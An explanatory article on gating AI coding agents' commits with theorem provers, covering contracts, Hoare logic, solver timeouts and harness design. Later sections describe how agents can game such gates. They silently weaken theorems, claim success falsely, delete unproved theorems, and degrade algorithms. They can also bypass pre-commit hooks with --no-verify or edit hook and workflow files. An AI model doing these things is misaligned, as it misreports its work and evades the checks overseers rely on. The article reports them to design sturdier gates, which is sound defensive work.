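# Using a theorem prover to decide which AI-written code may be committed

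## Specifications, proofs and coding agents

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, a precise logical statement of what the program must do or must never do. A theorem prover is a program that finds or checks such proofs. For decades few engineers outside research used formal verification, mainly because proofs took so much skilled labour. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs tools and revises its work with little human help, and by 2026 agents could write both code and proofs. A software project can therefore require a proof with every change and reject changes that lack one.

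*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that agents wrote and proved in Ada/SPARK, a version of the Ada language built for proof. It gives the usual reason for letting a prover decide which code may be committed. Agents produce code faster than any human team, and wrong code can get through review, but a valid proof holds no matter who or what wrote the code.

### One function, its contract and its proof

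Take a function that returns the largest element of a list of integers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, use it as their running example in a study of how language models write verified code. The implementation is the part that runs. One version, in loose notation:

```
largest [a]            =  a
largest (a, then rest) =  the larger of a and (largest rest)
```

The specification of a single function is its contract, and it has two parts. The precondition is what callers must ensure, here that the list is not empty. The postcondition is what the function then guarantees. For a list $xs$ and a result $m$ it reads

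$$m \in xs \;\wedge\; \forall x \in xs,\; x \le m .$$

The contract requires that the result $m$ be one of the elements and that no element exceed it. It does not specify how to find $m$. Both conditions are needed. Without the first, a function that adds up the absolute values of all the elements would satisfy the contract.

The proof is a separate text, in a formal language, which establishes that this implementation meets this contract. Its structure follows that of the code. If the list is just $[a]$, the result is $a$, which is in the list and is not exceeded by any element. If the list is longer, we assume that the function gives the right answer for the rest of the list after $a$. The result for the whole list is then the larger of $a$ and the largest element of the rest, so it is in the list and no element exceeds it. This is an argument by induction, and its two cases cover every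 non-empty list of integers.

Tests check a function only on particular lists. Suppose a programmer writes a loop that keeps a running maximum and starts it at 0 instead of at the first element. The function passes on $[3, 1, 2]$ and on every other list that contains a non-negative number, but on $[-3, -7]$ it returns 0, which is not in the list. A tester will catch the mistake only by trying an all-negative list. A sound prover will reject the code even if nobody thinks of such a list, because it accepts no proof of a false claim, and the claim that $m \in xs$ for every permitted input is false for this code. The precondition excludes the empty list, so a proof would not establish what the function does there.

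A proof of this kind establishes functional correctness, meaning that the code computes what its specification requires for every permitted input. Proving the absence of run-time errors is a weaker goal that often takes less effort. It shows that the code never overflows, reads out of bounds or uses uninitialised data, but not that its output is correct.

Theorem provers come in two main designs. With an automatic verifier such as Dafny or Verus, the author annotates the code and the tool derives proof obligations, which are logical statements that must hold for the code to meet its specification. An SMT solver, an automatic tool for formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data, then tries to prove them. With a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, the author builds the proof explicitly and a small component called the kernel checks each step. Leo de Moura, who created Lean,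 told Lorica (2026) in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* that Lean is a big piece of code, but that users have to trust only the kernel to rely on a proof.

### What a gate stands in front of

Programmers keep their code in a repository, which stores its history as a series of commits, or recorded sets of changes. People and agents mostly work on a branch, a separate line of commits, and later merge it into the main line. In continuous integration, developers merge all their work at least daily, and automated tests run before and after each merge (Continuous Delivery, *Continuous Integration*).

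A hosting service can require those runs to succeed before a change is merged. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that the owners of a repository can protect a branch and name the status checks it requires. Collaborators then cannot merge into the branch until those checks pass. A gate is any mechanical check like this that a change must pass before the project accepts it. In a proof gate, the check is a run of the theorem prover.

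It matters that the gate is separate from the agent's instructions. *ProofPatch* (2026), a paper on a review tool for Lean, says, "The gate, not the prompt, enforces the contracts." If a model changes a statement it was told to leave alone, the tool rejects the change, just as it would reject the same change from a person.

Day-to-day work with a theorem prover can look much like ordinary programming. The main difference is that a bad proof breaks the build. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports on a project to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, with many copies of the agent Claude Code running in parallel. Each copy has its own checkout of the repository, where it edits code, specifications and proofs. It runs the build command to check whether the proofs still hold, commits, pushes, and resolves merge conflicts with the other copies.

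### Hoare, Dijkstra and proof-carrying code

The idea of checking programs by computer is about as old as programming. Tony Hoare, in his 2003 proposal *The Verifying Compiler*, credits Alan Turing (1949) with using assertions to check a large routine, John McCarthy (1963) with the idea that a computer might check its own programs, and Robert Floyd (1967) with combining the two.

In 1969, Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the notation $P\{Q\}R$, which means that if $P$ is true before program $Q$ starts, $R$ will be true when it finishes. His worked example divides $x$ by $y$ through repeated subtraction and proves, in twelve formal lines, that the quotient $q$ and remainder $r$ satisfy $x = r + y \times q$ with $r < y$. Hoare acknowledged that such a proof is limited to runs that finish. If $y = 0$, the program subtracts zero for ever, yet the theorem still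 holds. The definition that Li and colleagues use for verified code generation also requires termination.

In his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer* (1972), Edsger Dijkstra argued that a program and its proof should grow "hand in hand". He said that testing can show that bugs are present but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence", so a programmer needs a proof. But writing the program first and proving it afterwards only adds to the programmer's burden. Dijkstra wanted programmers to ask first what a convincing proof would look like, then write a program that fits it. His later paper *Formal Techniques and Sizeable Programs* drew the same distinction between proving a program after it is written and deriving it in a way that guarantees it satisfies the proof's requirements.

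In the 1972 lecture, Dijkstra also described something close to a proof gate. He wanted a rule that nobody write a loop without proving that it terminates and stating its invariant (a statement that stays true throughout the loop). He saw no way to enforce the rule mechanically, because that would take "some sort of automatic theorem prover for which I have no existence proof", so he left it to the programmer's discipline.

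Proof-carrying code made the refusal mechanical, though for a narrower purpose. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) considered an operating system that receives a program from an untrusted source. The following year, George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* set out the general scheme. The host publishes a safety policy, and the producer sends machine code with a proof attached. The host uses the code and the policy to compute the exact statement that must be proved, checks that the attached proof proves it, and only then runs the program. The producer may be slow to find the proof, but the host's check is quick and happens once, however often the program runs. The scheme doesn't need cryptographic signatures, because if somebody tampers with the code or the proof on the way, the check nearly always fails, and if it still passes, the altered code is also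 safe.

"Safe" here means only that the code satisfies the policy. Necula's main example is a hand-optimised routine that adds up the integers in a list. Its postcondition requires only that the result be an integer, so a routine that computed the wrong sum would still have passed if its memory accesses were allowed.

A proof gate for coding agents has the same structure, with the project as the host and the agent as the untrusted producer. The main differences are that the contracts may now specify correct results as well as safe behaviour, and that the gate controls what enters the repository instead of what runs on the machine.

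### Correct by construction, and proved before acceptance

Writers on AI often call code that arrives with a proof "correct by construction". In the strict sense, which comes from Dijkstra, the phrase refers to a way of writing programs, described by Runge, Bordis and colleagues (2022) in *Flexible Correct-by-Construction Programming*. The developer starts with a precondition, a postcondition and a hole where the program should be, then fills the hole by applying rules from a fixed set of eight. One rule splits a hole into two consecutive ones, provided the developer names a condition that the first part will establish and the second can start from. The rule for loops requires an invariant, plus a quantity that shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below zero, which guarantees that the loop ends. For a method that finds the largest element of a list, the invariant is that the current candidate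 is the largest element examined so far, and the shrinking quantity is the number of elements left to examine. Once no hole remains, the program is finished, and the checks made along the way prove it correct. The classic rules are rigid, since they admit one language construct at a time and need special tools, and Runge and colleagues wrote their paper to loosen them.

Most current systems for language models do what Dijkstra advised against. According to Li and colleagues, the model usually writes a complete program, then looks for a proof, then patches one or the other when the prover rejects the proof. In their example of what can go wrong, a second version of the list function walks along the list with a running maximum, this time starting from a correct value. It is shorter than the recursive version and returns the same values, but induction on the postcondition no longer works directly.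 The proof needs a more general lemma about what the walk returns from *any* starting value, and the contract gives no hint of that lemma. An agent that has chosen this version must either discover the lemma or discard the code.

When Li and colleagues had models plan the program and proof together before writing either, the models solved more tasks than either baseline in all twelve pairings of benchmark and model. They ran each configuration only once, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but its consistency suggests that Dijkstra's advice holds for language models too. The order of work affects how often an agent succeeds and how much effort it wastes, but not which code the gate accepts, because the gate checks only the finished code, contract and proof.

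### Why proofs stayed rare

The standard example of how much work a proof takes is seL4, a microkernel (the minimal core of an operating system) whose developers completed their proof of functional correctness in 2009. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C. The proof has 200,000 lines of Isabelle and took about 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Martin Kleppmann (2025) calculates that this is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of labour for every line of code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, the proof covered only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines. It left out the start-up code and a further 600 lines of assembly.

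The figure of 20 person-years somewhat overstates the effort a second such kernel would have taken, because roughly nine of those years went into tools, libraries and frameworks. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years. Designing and writing seL4 had taken only 2.2, so the proof would still have been most of the work.

Few projects could justify that. Kleppmann argues that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them, and that users bear most of the cost of bugs while developers would have to pay for the proofs. He guesses that a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs. Hoare wrote in 1969 that proofs of substantial programs would not become widespread until much more powerful proof techniques existed. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalled a common belief that some fatal accident would eventually convert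 software managers to proof, but none did. After a software fault destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the response was more testing. Hoare also conceded that he had been wrong to set proof against testing, since each adds evidence the other lacks. By his account, industry finally became interested because of hackers, who exploit flaws that no reasonable set of tests would reach.

### Kleppmann's argument

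In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. He argued that verification would get cheaper because language models were becoming good at writing proof scripts, and he expected them to stop needing a specialist's guidance within a few years. He also argued that demand would grow, because if agents write most of the code, somebody has to review it, and he would rather have the code proved correct than rely on a reviewer.

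The argument depends most on the claim that a language model's errors do little harm in a proof. Language models produce confident nonsense, which is a serious defect in nearly everything else they write, but here the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent tries again, losing only some time and computation. Proof-carrying code relied on the same asymmetry between producing a proof and checking it, and here the producer is a language model.

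Experience since then supports the claim about labour, with some qualifications. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code proved the correctness of one stage of CertiCoq, a verified compiler. A first-hand account, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), reports that this took about four days and produced 7,800 lines of proof, whereas a comparable proof by hand had taken several months. The researcher wrote none of the proof text, but the agent had the earlier proof to adapt, and the researcher had to explain the reasoning in a few places where the agent got stuck.

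The same account warns that models sometimes weaken a theorem, without disclosing the change, to make it easier to prove. This matters for Kleppmann's central step because the checker will accept a valid proof of the weaker theorem. Kleppmann expected the difficulty to move from proofs to specifications, which he considered an improvement because specifications are much quicker to write. He also suggested that programmers might stop reading AI-generated code, as they long ago stopped reading the machine code that compilers produce.

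That last suggestion would require the specification to cover everything a reader of the code would have noticed. Speed is easy to leave out. A scan through every element may satisfy a contract for searching a sorted list, and it is much easier to prove correct than a binary search but much slower on long lists. To catch such cases, Li and colleagues' system runs a second check after Lean has accepted the proof, which assesses whether the code uses the kind of algorithm the task called for.

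## How a prover accepts or rejects a piece of code

A theorem prover checks code without running it. A tool turns the code and its contract into proof obligations, and the code passes if the prover proves every obligation. The translation follows fixed rules, except that somebody has to supply an invariant for each loop. Proving the obligations is harder, and a prover can fail even when the code is correct.

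### Working backwards from the postcondition

Logicians now usually write a command $c$ with precondition $P$ and postcondition $Q$ as $\{P\}\;c\;\{Q\}$, which they call a Hoare triple. As in Hoare's original version, it means that if $P$ holds before $c$ runs and $c$ finishes, $Q$ holds afterward. For example, $\{X = 0\}\; X := X + 1\; \{X = 1\}$ is a valid triple from *Hoare Logic, Part I*, a chapter of Software Foundations, an online textbook written in Rocq.

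To check a triple, a verifier can start from $Q$ and work backwards through the code. At each command it computes the weakest precondition $wp(c, Q)$, the least demanding condition on the state before $c$ that guarantees $Q$ afterwards. Dijkstra, who introduced the idea, also required $c$ to terminate. If we leave termination for a separate proof, the triple is valid exactly when

$$P \Rightarrow wp(c, Q),$$

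and this implication is the proof obligation.

For an assignment, the weakest precondition is a substitution:

$$wp(x := e,\; Q) \;=\; Q[e/x],$$

which means $Q$ with $e$ written in place of every $x$. To have $X = 1$ after $X := X + Y$, we need $X + Y = 1$ before it. The rule looks backward to almost everyone at first, as Software Foundations admits, but the obvious forward rule is wrong. It would let us conclude $X = e$ after any assignment $X := e$, and for $X := X + 1$ that gives $X = X + 1$, which no number satisfies.

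For two commands in a row, the verifier handles the last one first and passes the result to the one before. For a branch, it computes a condition for each side and attaches the test to it:

$$wp(\text{if } b \text{ then } c_1 \text{ else } c_2,\; Q) \;=\; (b \Rightarrow wp(c_1, Q)) \wedge (\neg b \Rightarrow wp(c_2, Q)).$$

Suppose the code sets $Y$ to 2 if $X = 0$ and to $X + 1$ otherwise, and the postcondition is $X \le Y$. The rule gives $(X = 0 \Rightarrow X \le 2) \wedge (X \ne 0 \Rightarrow X \le X + 1)$. Both parts are always true, so the code needs no precondition.

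Calculating a weakest precondition takes no ingenuity, though the formulas get long. *Hybrid Mechanical and Agentic Specification Inference* (Grieskamp, Zhang and Kashyap, 2026) computes weakest preconditions for Move, a language for blockchain programs, and reports that the raw formula for a twenty-line function can have hundreds of terms. The calculation also finds cases that a programmer might forget. One example in the paper subtracts an amount from one account and adds it to another. The contract the tool derives has a separate case for a transfer from an account to itself, which leaves the balance unchanged.

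### The average of two integers

Take a function that averages two unsigned 32-bit integers $a$ and $b$. Each of them lies between 0 and $M = 2^{32} - 1$. The obvious code is

```
r = (a + b) / 2
```

where the division rounds down. Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, treats a machine integer as a mathematical integer with limits on its range, as Verus' *Integer types* explains. According to Verus' *Proving Absence of Overflow*, every arithmetic operation in code that will run then creates an obligation to show that the result stays within those limits. The author does not have to ask for it. For the addition above, the obligation is

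$$0 \le a \le M \;\wedge\; 0 \le b \le M \;\Rightarrow\; a + b \le M .$$

It is false, because if $a = b = 2^{31}$, the sum is $2^{32}$, one more than $M$. On a machine where the sum wraps round to 0, the function would return 0 instead of $2^{31}$. A verifier that checks for overflow therefore rejects the code, regardless of its postcondition.

One repair is to add a precondition. The weakest one that works is $a + b \le M$, and any stronger condition will do as well. In a similar example, Verus' guide requires both inputs to be below a million. But then every caller has to prove that its inputs are that small. Changing the arithmetic asks less of callers:

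```
requires  a <= b
ensures   a <= r and r <= b

r = a + (b - a) / 2
```

The verifier now has to establish that $b - a$ is not negative, that the final sum does not exceed $M$, and that the postcondition holds. All of this can be done by hand. Let $d = b - a$. The precondition gives $d \ge 0$, which takes care of the subtraction. Half of a non-negative integer, rounded down, lies between 0 and the integer itself, so $0 \le \lfloor d/2 \rfloor \le d$. Adding $a$ throughout gives

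$$a \;\le\; a + \lfloor d/2 \rfloor \;\le\; a + d = b .$$

The middle term is $r$, so the postcondition holds, and since $b \le M$ the sum cannot overflow. For $a = b = 2^{31}$ the function correctly returns $2^{31}$. The precondition is necessary because with $a = 5$ and $b = 3$, $b - a$ would be negative.

This contract is loose, because a function that returned $a$ would also satisfy it. A tighter postcondition is $r = \lfloor (a + b)/2 \rfloor$, where the sum is part of the specification and so uses unbounded integers. The same code satisfies this postcondition, because $a$ is an integer and can move inside the floor: $a + \lfloor (b-a)/2 \rfloor = \lfloor (2a + b - a)/2 \rfloor = \lfloor (a+b)/2 \rfloor$.

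Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, describes how this overflow bug in the midpoint calculation sat for about nine years in the binary search that Bloch had written for Java's standard library, until it broke somebody's program. The bug appears only on arrays of about a billion elements or more. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* had the same bug in a binary search that Bentley had proved correct. The book said that the midpoint line sets a variable to the average of two others, which is true of mathematical integers but not of machine integers, whose sum can overflow. An automated check finds the error at once. Erkok, in *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch*, submits the midpoint formula for signed 32-bit integers and gets back a violation with both inputs equal to 2,147,483,647, for which the computed midpoint is $-1$. Bloch concluded that programmers have to test a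 program as well as prove it correct, although a proof that also ruled out overflow would have been enough to catch this bug.

### Loops and function calls

A loop breaks the backward calculation, because the verifier doesn't know how many times to go through the body. The invariant gets round this. Cramer and McIntyre (2025), in *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, compare it to the induction hypothesis in a proof about the number of passes. They illustrate it with a procedure that doubles a number by counting, which in loose notation is

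```
r = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    r = r + 2
    i = i + 1
```

The postcondition is $r = 2n$. A suitable invariant is $r = 2i \wedge i \le n$, and it creates three obligations:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{entry:} \quad & 0 = 2 \cdot 0 \;\wedge\; 0 \le n \\
\text{each pass:} \quad & r = 2i \;\wedge\; i \le n \;\wedge\; i < n \;\Rightarrow\; r + 2 = 2(i+1) \;\wedge\; i + 1 \le n \\
\text{exit:} \quad & r = 2i \;\wedge\; i \le n \;\wedge\; \neg(i < n) \;\Rightarrow\; r = 2n
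\end{aligned}
$$

The invariant must hold before the loop starts, and it does because $n$ is unsigned. The assignment rule gives the obligation for each pass by replacing $r$ with $r + 2$ and $i$ with $i + 1$ in the invariant. On exit, the invariant gives $i \le n$ and the failed loop condition gives $i \ge n$, so $i = n$ and $r = 2n$. If the variables are 32-bit integers, the prover must also show that $r + 2$ does not overflow. Inside the loop $r + 2 = 2(i + 1) \le 2n$, so the precondition $2n \le M$ is enough, where $M$ is the largest value the type can hold. To prove termination, the prover uses $n - i$, which decreases on every pass.

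The verifier keeps only the invariant of a loop. In Grieskamp and colleagues' encoding, the tool cuts the jump back to the start of the loop and treats every variable that the loop changes as having an arbitrary value, limited only by the invariant. The proof therefore can't use a true fact about the loop that the author left out of the invariant. Tools can compute weakest preconditions automatically for loop-free code, but despite decades of research, no complete method exists for finding invariants. An agent has to propose them, and the verifier tests them by trying to prove the resulting obligations.

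The verifier handles calls similarly, using the called function's contract in place of its body. According to the Dafny documentation, the verifier must prove a function's precondition at each call and may then assume its postcondition. This lets a tool check a large program one function at a time, but a correct caller can fail verification if the called function's contract omits a fact the caller needs.

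### Solvers and kernels

In Dafny, Verus and SPARK, the author writes the code, contracts and loop invariants, and sometimes adds intermediate assertions or lemmas as hints. The tool then passes its proof obligations to an SMT solver. To prove that $A$ implies $B$, the solver looks for values that make $A$ true and $B$ false. If it establishes that none exist, it has proved the obligation. If it finds some, it returns them as a possible counterexample, such as $a = b = 2^{31}$ for the faulty average. It may also run out of time or stop without an answer.

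An error message from a prover can name the check that might fail and give an example of when. *spark tools*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides on SPARK's verifier GNATprove, shows the message "divide by zero might fail (e.g. when B = 0)". A timeout message is much less informative. The Dafny documentation notes that by default it names only the definition that ran out of time, because Dafny sends all of a definition's assertions to the solver together.

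With Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, the author also writes the proof, usually as a script of commands called tactics. Each tactic replaces the current goal with simpler ones until none remain, and the kernel checks the result. A failed proof leaves the author with an open goal, which consists of a statement still to prove and the facts available for proving it.

Software Foundations gives a small example using the branching program from earlier. The first tactic applies the rule for branches and splits the goal in two. The textbook's own automation then proves the "else" side but makes no progress on the "then" side. The proof of that side requires the fact $X = 0$, but the available hypothesis is that the program's equality test returned "true". The person writing the proof has to unfold a definition and cite a theorem that connects the two before the automation can finish. Until then the goal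 stays open, although it is true and the program is correct.

The two designs are growing closer. Lean's *Verification Conditions* describes a tactic called `mvcgen` that, much like Dafny, turns a statement about a program into invariants and proof obligations that together suffice to prove it. Another tactic, `grind`, uses methods from SMT solvers but produces an ordinary proof for the kernel to check. Lean's developers say that generating obligations inside proof assistants had not scaled well until recently. In their preliminary results from 2026, a Dafny-style verifier built in Lean went from about three times slower than Dafny to faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks. If results like these hold up, a project will be able to have both an automatic search and a proof that a small kernel can check.

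### Correct code that a prover rejects

Verus' *Devising Loop Invariants* gives an example in which Verus rejects correct code. A function computes the $n$-th Fibonacci number with a loop that keeps the last two values and adds them. The precondition requires the answer to fit in an unsigned 64-bit integer, so $n$ can be at most 93. Testing the function on all 94 permitted inputs would give the right answer every time, but Verus still reports an unsatisfied postcondition and a possible overflow.

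The loop has no invariant, so after it ends the verifier can use only the fact that $i \ge n$. The tutorial removes the postcondition error by adding two invariants, that the current value is the $i$-th Fibonacci number and that $i$ never exceeds $n$. The overflow error remains. The author also has to add that the previous value is the Fibonacci number before the current one, and restate inside the loop that the final answer fits in 64 bits. Even then, the solver cannot infer that the earlier Fibonacci numbers fit because the last one does, since that step needs a proof by induction. The author writes a lemma that Fibonacci numbers never decrease, proves it by calling it recursively, and calls it in the loop. Verus then accepts the function, and none of these additions change the instructions that run on the machine.

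A rejection can have several causes. *Explaining Counterexamples* (Becker, Belo Lourenço and Marché, 2021) lists an error in the program, a gap in its annotations and a limitation of the prover. Each needs a different repair, and the prover cannot distinguish them. AdaCore's GNATprove guide, *How to Investigate Unproved Checks*, divides them further into six. For instance, the assertion may be wrong even though the code is right, or the tool may not model a language feature, such as square roots, precisely.

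Sometimes a proof fails because the solver doesn't use facts it already has. In a second example from Verus' tutorial, a function checks whether a bank balance ever drops below zero, and the proof fails at a sum over the first few transactions. The fix is to add an assertion that two ways of writing the same sequence are equal. The assertion contains no new information, but it causes the solver to apply its axioms about equal sequences, and the proof then succeeds.

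### Why a timeout has to count as a rejection

Improving the prover cannot remove these failures entirely. The triple $\{\text{true}\}\;c\;\{\text{false}\}$ is valid only if $c$ never finishes, because no final state satisfies "false". A prover that could decide every triple could therefore decide whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

Even with the invariants supplied, the remaining problem is undecidable. According to the Dafny documentation, there is no general procedure for formulas that multiply variables together, or for arbitrary formulas with quantifiers such as "for all" and "there exists". Solvers use heuristics for these formulas, but the heuristics often fail, sometimes even on simple facts. For example, clearing the last bit of a 32-bit number never makes it larger. Dafny proves this easily when the number is a string of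 bits. When the number starts as an integer but the comparison is still between strings of bits, the proof takes about seven times as much solver effort. When the comparison is between integers, Dafny cannot prove it.

The proof by hand for the averaging function took only a few lines. A tool could in principle check every case instead, because a real computer has finite memory, but this function alone has $2^{64}$ pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years.

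The solver must have a time limit, and the only safe rule is for the gate to reject the change when the solver reaches it. The solver can time out on correct code as well as on code with a bug. A gate that let timeouts through would most easily accept code too tangled to analyse, which would also give an agent a way past the check. Solidity's *SMTChecker and Formal Verification* describes the same policy in a verifier for Ethereum contracts. If the solver can't prove or refute a property in time, the tool reports that a failure "might happen here".

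With a sound prover, the gate therefore never accepts code that violates its contract, but it rejects some code that satisfies it. More computing time helps with only some of these rejections. According to AdaCore's guide, a higher time limit may help if the provers report that they reached the limit, but not if they report that they "gave up". If they gave up, the author has to try another prover, add an assertion or a lemma, or restructure the code. A small edit elsewhere can also turn a success into a timeout. The guide also allows a person to review an unproved check and record it as trusted, but an agent that could do this for its own code would be deciding for itself what to commit.

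False rejections can also affect the code that is eventually accepted. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) had an agent write and prove a small SAT solver (a program that checks whether a logical formula can be true) in Rocq. The agent would make a function's algorithm worse if that made something easier to prove. A gate encourages this when it rejects a fast version that lacks a proof and accepts a slow version that has one.

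### Feedback that an agent can use

An agent's first attempt at a proof often fails, so a lot depends on what it learns from the rejection. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), five models wrote proofs about program equivalence in two languages. Without feedback, 56.4% of the proofs were correct. When the models could revise their proofs using messages from the verifier and an SMT solver, 79.7% were correct, and one model, Opus, rose from 54.5% to 97.5%. Some of the gain may come from having more attempts rather than from the messages, because the lower figures count only the first response and the higher ones count the final proof after revision. Whether the models could repair a proof also depended on how it had failed. When a rejected proof was well formed and reached the right conclusion but contained a bad step, they repaired it in 125 of 159 cases.

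Knowing the precise location of a failure helps an agent decide what to repair. When a condition has several parts, GNATprove tries to report the smallest part it cannot prove, according to *How the Analyzer can Help the User Help the Analyzer* (2021). It may also suggest a fix, such as mentioning a particular variable in a loop invariant. In a tool Cramer and McIntyre built for GPT-4o, an older model, the prompt after a failed attempt contained the rejected code, GNATprove's messages and the lines they referred to.

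Counterexamples are more concrete, but an agent has to interpret them. *ExVerus* (2026) argues that Verus's messages are often too coarse to show why a proof failed, and its system generates counterexamples in terms of the source code to guide the repair. Suppose an agent leaves $i \le n$ out of the invariant for the doubling loop. The exit obligation then fails, and a solver might return $n = 3$, $i = 5$, $r = 10$. These values satisfy the rest of the invariant but not $r = 2n$, and no run of the program reaches them. An agent that mistook them for a bug would start changing correct code. If it ran the function on $n = 3$ instead, it would get the right answer, 6, and could conclude that the invariant was missing $i \le n$. AdaCore's guide likewise recommends testing the code and its assertions on representative inputs before looking for faults in the proof.

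When a proof times out, the tool has to do more work to give useful feedback. Dafny can check each assertion separately to show which one is slow. Grieskamp and colleagues went further and designed their verifier's output for an agent to read. In one session, the agent had to specify a function that computes a power by repeated multiplication. The verifier unrolled the first few passes of the loop and showed the values of the variables, which the agent used to work out the invariant. The proof then timed out after five seconds. The verifier reported that the obligation mixed quantifiers with multiplication, and it identified a recursive definition that the solver had expanded more than 55,000 times. The agent wrote lemmas showing that the loop overflows exactly when its last multiplication does. This let it state the overflow condition without a quantifier, and the next attempt passed.

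When the agent could also use the tool that computes weakest preconditions, more of its first submissions were accepted. The share rose from 37% to between 63% and 65% for the cheaper of the two models, and from 62% to between 68% and 71% for the stronger one. Part of this gain comes directly from the tool, which writes the complete contract for code without loops. The final success rates were about the same with and without the tool, which suggests that an agent with poorer feedback can often reach the same result after more rejected attempts.

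An open goal in a proof assistant shows an agent exactly what it still has to prove. Spiwack found that the agent often recognised from an error message that a lemma was missing in another file and added it, whereas conventional automation would have stopped at the error. When the agent concluded that a statement was unprovable, it explained why with counterexamples, and Spiwack found these explanations quite good.

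A failed proof also gives an agent a reason to weaken the contract. Grieskamp and colleagues instruct their agent to respond to timeouts by trying stronger invariants first, then helper definitions, lemmas and explicit proof scripts. They forbid it to weaken a postcondition to make a timeout go away. A separate checker, outside the agent's workspace, also rejected empty postconditions, invented preconditions and any change to the compiled code.

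## From an agent's edit to an accepted commit

A prover's result applies only to the version of the code it checked. To decide what enters a repository, a project needs a harness, which is a program that runs the agent, calls the prover, and keeps or discards the agent's work. The harness also has to lock the specification in advance, limit the number of attempts, and prevent the agent from committing code on its own.

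### The loop

```
S      = the approved specification
base   = the last accepted commit
work   = a private copy of base
errors = none

repeat up to N times:
    work = the agent's next version, given S and errors
    if the agent reports that S is false:
        send the report to whoever owns S, and stop
    trial = a fresh copy of base, plus the edits the agent may make
    if trial changes S:
        errors = "specification changed"
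    else:
        errors = the prover's errors on trial    # a timeout is an error
        if there are none:
            commit trial, and stop

discard work                                     # base has not changed
```

The specification comes first so that the agent cannot weaken it. *RAIN* (2026), a system in which agents write Rocq proofs, records the target statement before the agent starts and checks afterwards whether it has changed. If it has, RAIN rejects the proof, even if Rocq accepts the whole project. RAIN also ignores the agent's closing message, since the agent can claim success when the file does not contain a complete proof.

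Checking the agent's work in a fresh copy of the repository discards edits that the agent had no permission to make. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build verified Lean repositories, the agent sees the full repository but may fill in only marked regions. The grader copies those regions into a clean repository and compiles the result. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) similarly requires the whole package to verify again against the unchanged, human-written contracts.

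The gate also needs a list of what the agent must prove. If it checks only that every theorem in the repository has a proof, an agent can pass by deleting any theorem it hasn't proved. This kind of mistake is common. *Bounded Loops* (2026) examines 69 agent loops and records 47 instances of a gate passing because the thing it was meant to check was gone.

The limit $N$ is needed because repeated failures don't show whether a proof is hard or impossible. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) translated specifications of distributed systems into Verus and gave eleven models up to ten tries at each proof. The weakest models used all ten tries on nearly every proof and almost never succeeded.

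If every attempt fails, the accepted code stays unchanged. Working in small steps limits how much work is lost. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026), a report on a Lean project in mathematical physics, describes changing one mathematical unit at a time, then building, checking and committing, so that any regression comes from a single commit that the project can revert. It also warns that checking against cached files after a failed build certifies the old state of the project.

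A project can discard a change but keep the partial proofs in it. *Choir* (Qi and Weber, 2026) describes a protocol that lets many contributors' agents formalise mathematics in one GitHub repository. If a submission nearly succeeds, the project's coordinating agent can republish the task with the partial proof as its starting point.

### Where the prover can run

The same prover can run at several points between the edit and the merge. Running it earlier shows the agent its errors sooner, but also gives the agent more control over the check.

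The earliest point is the build. `dafny build` can package code as a library file, and according to the Dafny user guide, such a file guarantees that Dafny verified the code inside it. Dafny doesn't verify the library again when another project uses it, and by default it also skips files that the code includes. Failures in skipped files can go unnoticed, so users should eventually check every file, according to the guide. An agent that runs the build in its own workspace chooses the files and options.

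A harness can also run the prover in a hook, a script that starts automatically after each edit or other action. A related tool, lemmafit, builds verification into a Claude Code session. Fernanda explains in *New open tool* that it activates when the agent's plan contains program logic, has the agent write that logic in a language built for verification, and guides it through the proofs. Checks like these catch mistakes while the agent is still working on the code. The agent can switch off a hook's checks if it can edit the hook's script or settings.

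The next opportunity to check the code is at the local commit. Git runs a pre-commit hook before it records a commit, but according to Git's manual, the `--no-verify` option bypasses the hook. An agent with a command line can use that option as easily as a person can, and might do so only because the hook is slow and the agent's instructions say to commit. *Mandatory Use of Git Hooks* (2020) argues that developers can disable anything that runs on their own machines, so a project should enforce its policy on the server.

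The server runs the prover on each proposed change before merging it. *LemmaScript (Tech Preview)*, from midspiral, supplies a ready-made GitHub workflow that regenerates the verification files, runs the verifier and fails the build if any committed generated file is out of date. Because the agent does not run this check, the project can use it to decide whether to accept a change, but only if the check is set up with some care.

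GitHub treats a skipped or neutral check as satisfying a requirement, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out, so a proof job that doesn't run must be reported as a failure. The agent's change might also edit the file that starts the workflow, since that file is usually in the repository. Qi and Weber's gate avoids this problem by taking its rules from the commit the change is based on, not from the change itself. It also rebuilds every submission from source, and contributors can only propose changes because they have no write access to the repository.

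The coordinating agent in Choir can merge code, using a command that works only if every required check is present and the blocking ones have passed. This protects against a bad submission, but maintainers who don't trust the coordinating agent would also need GitHub to block direct merges.

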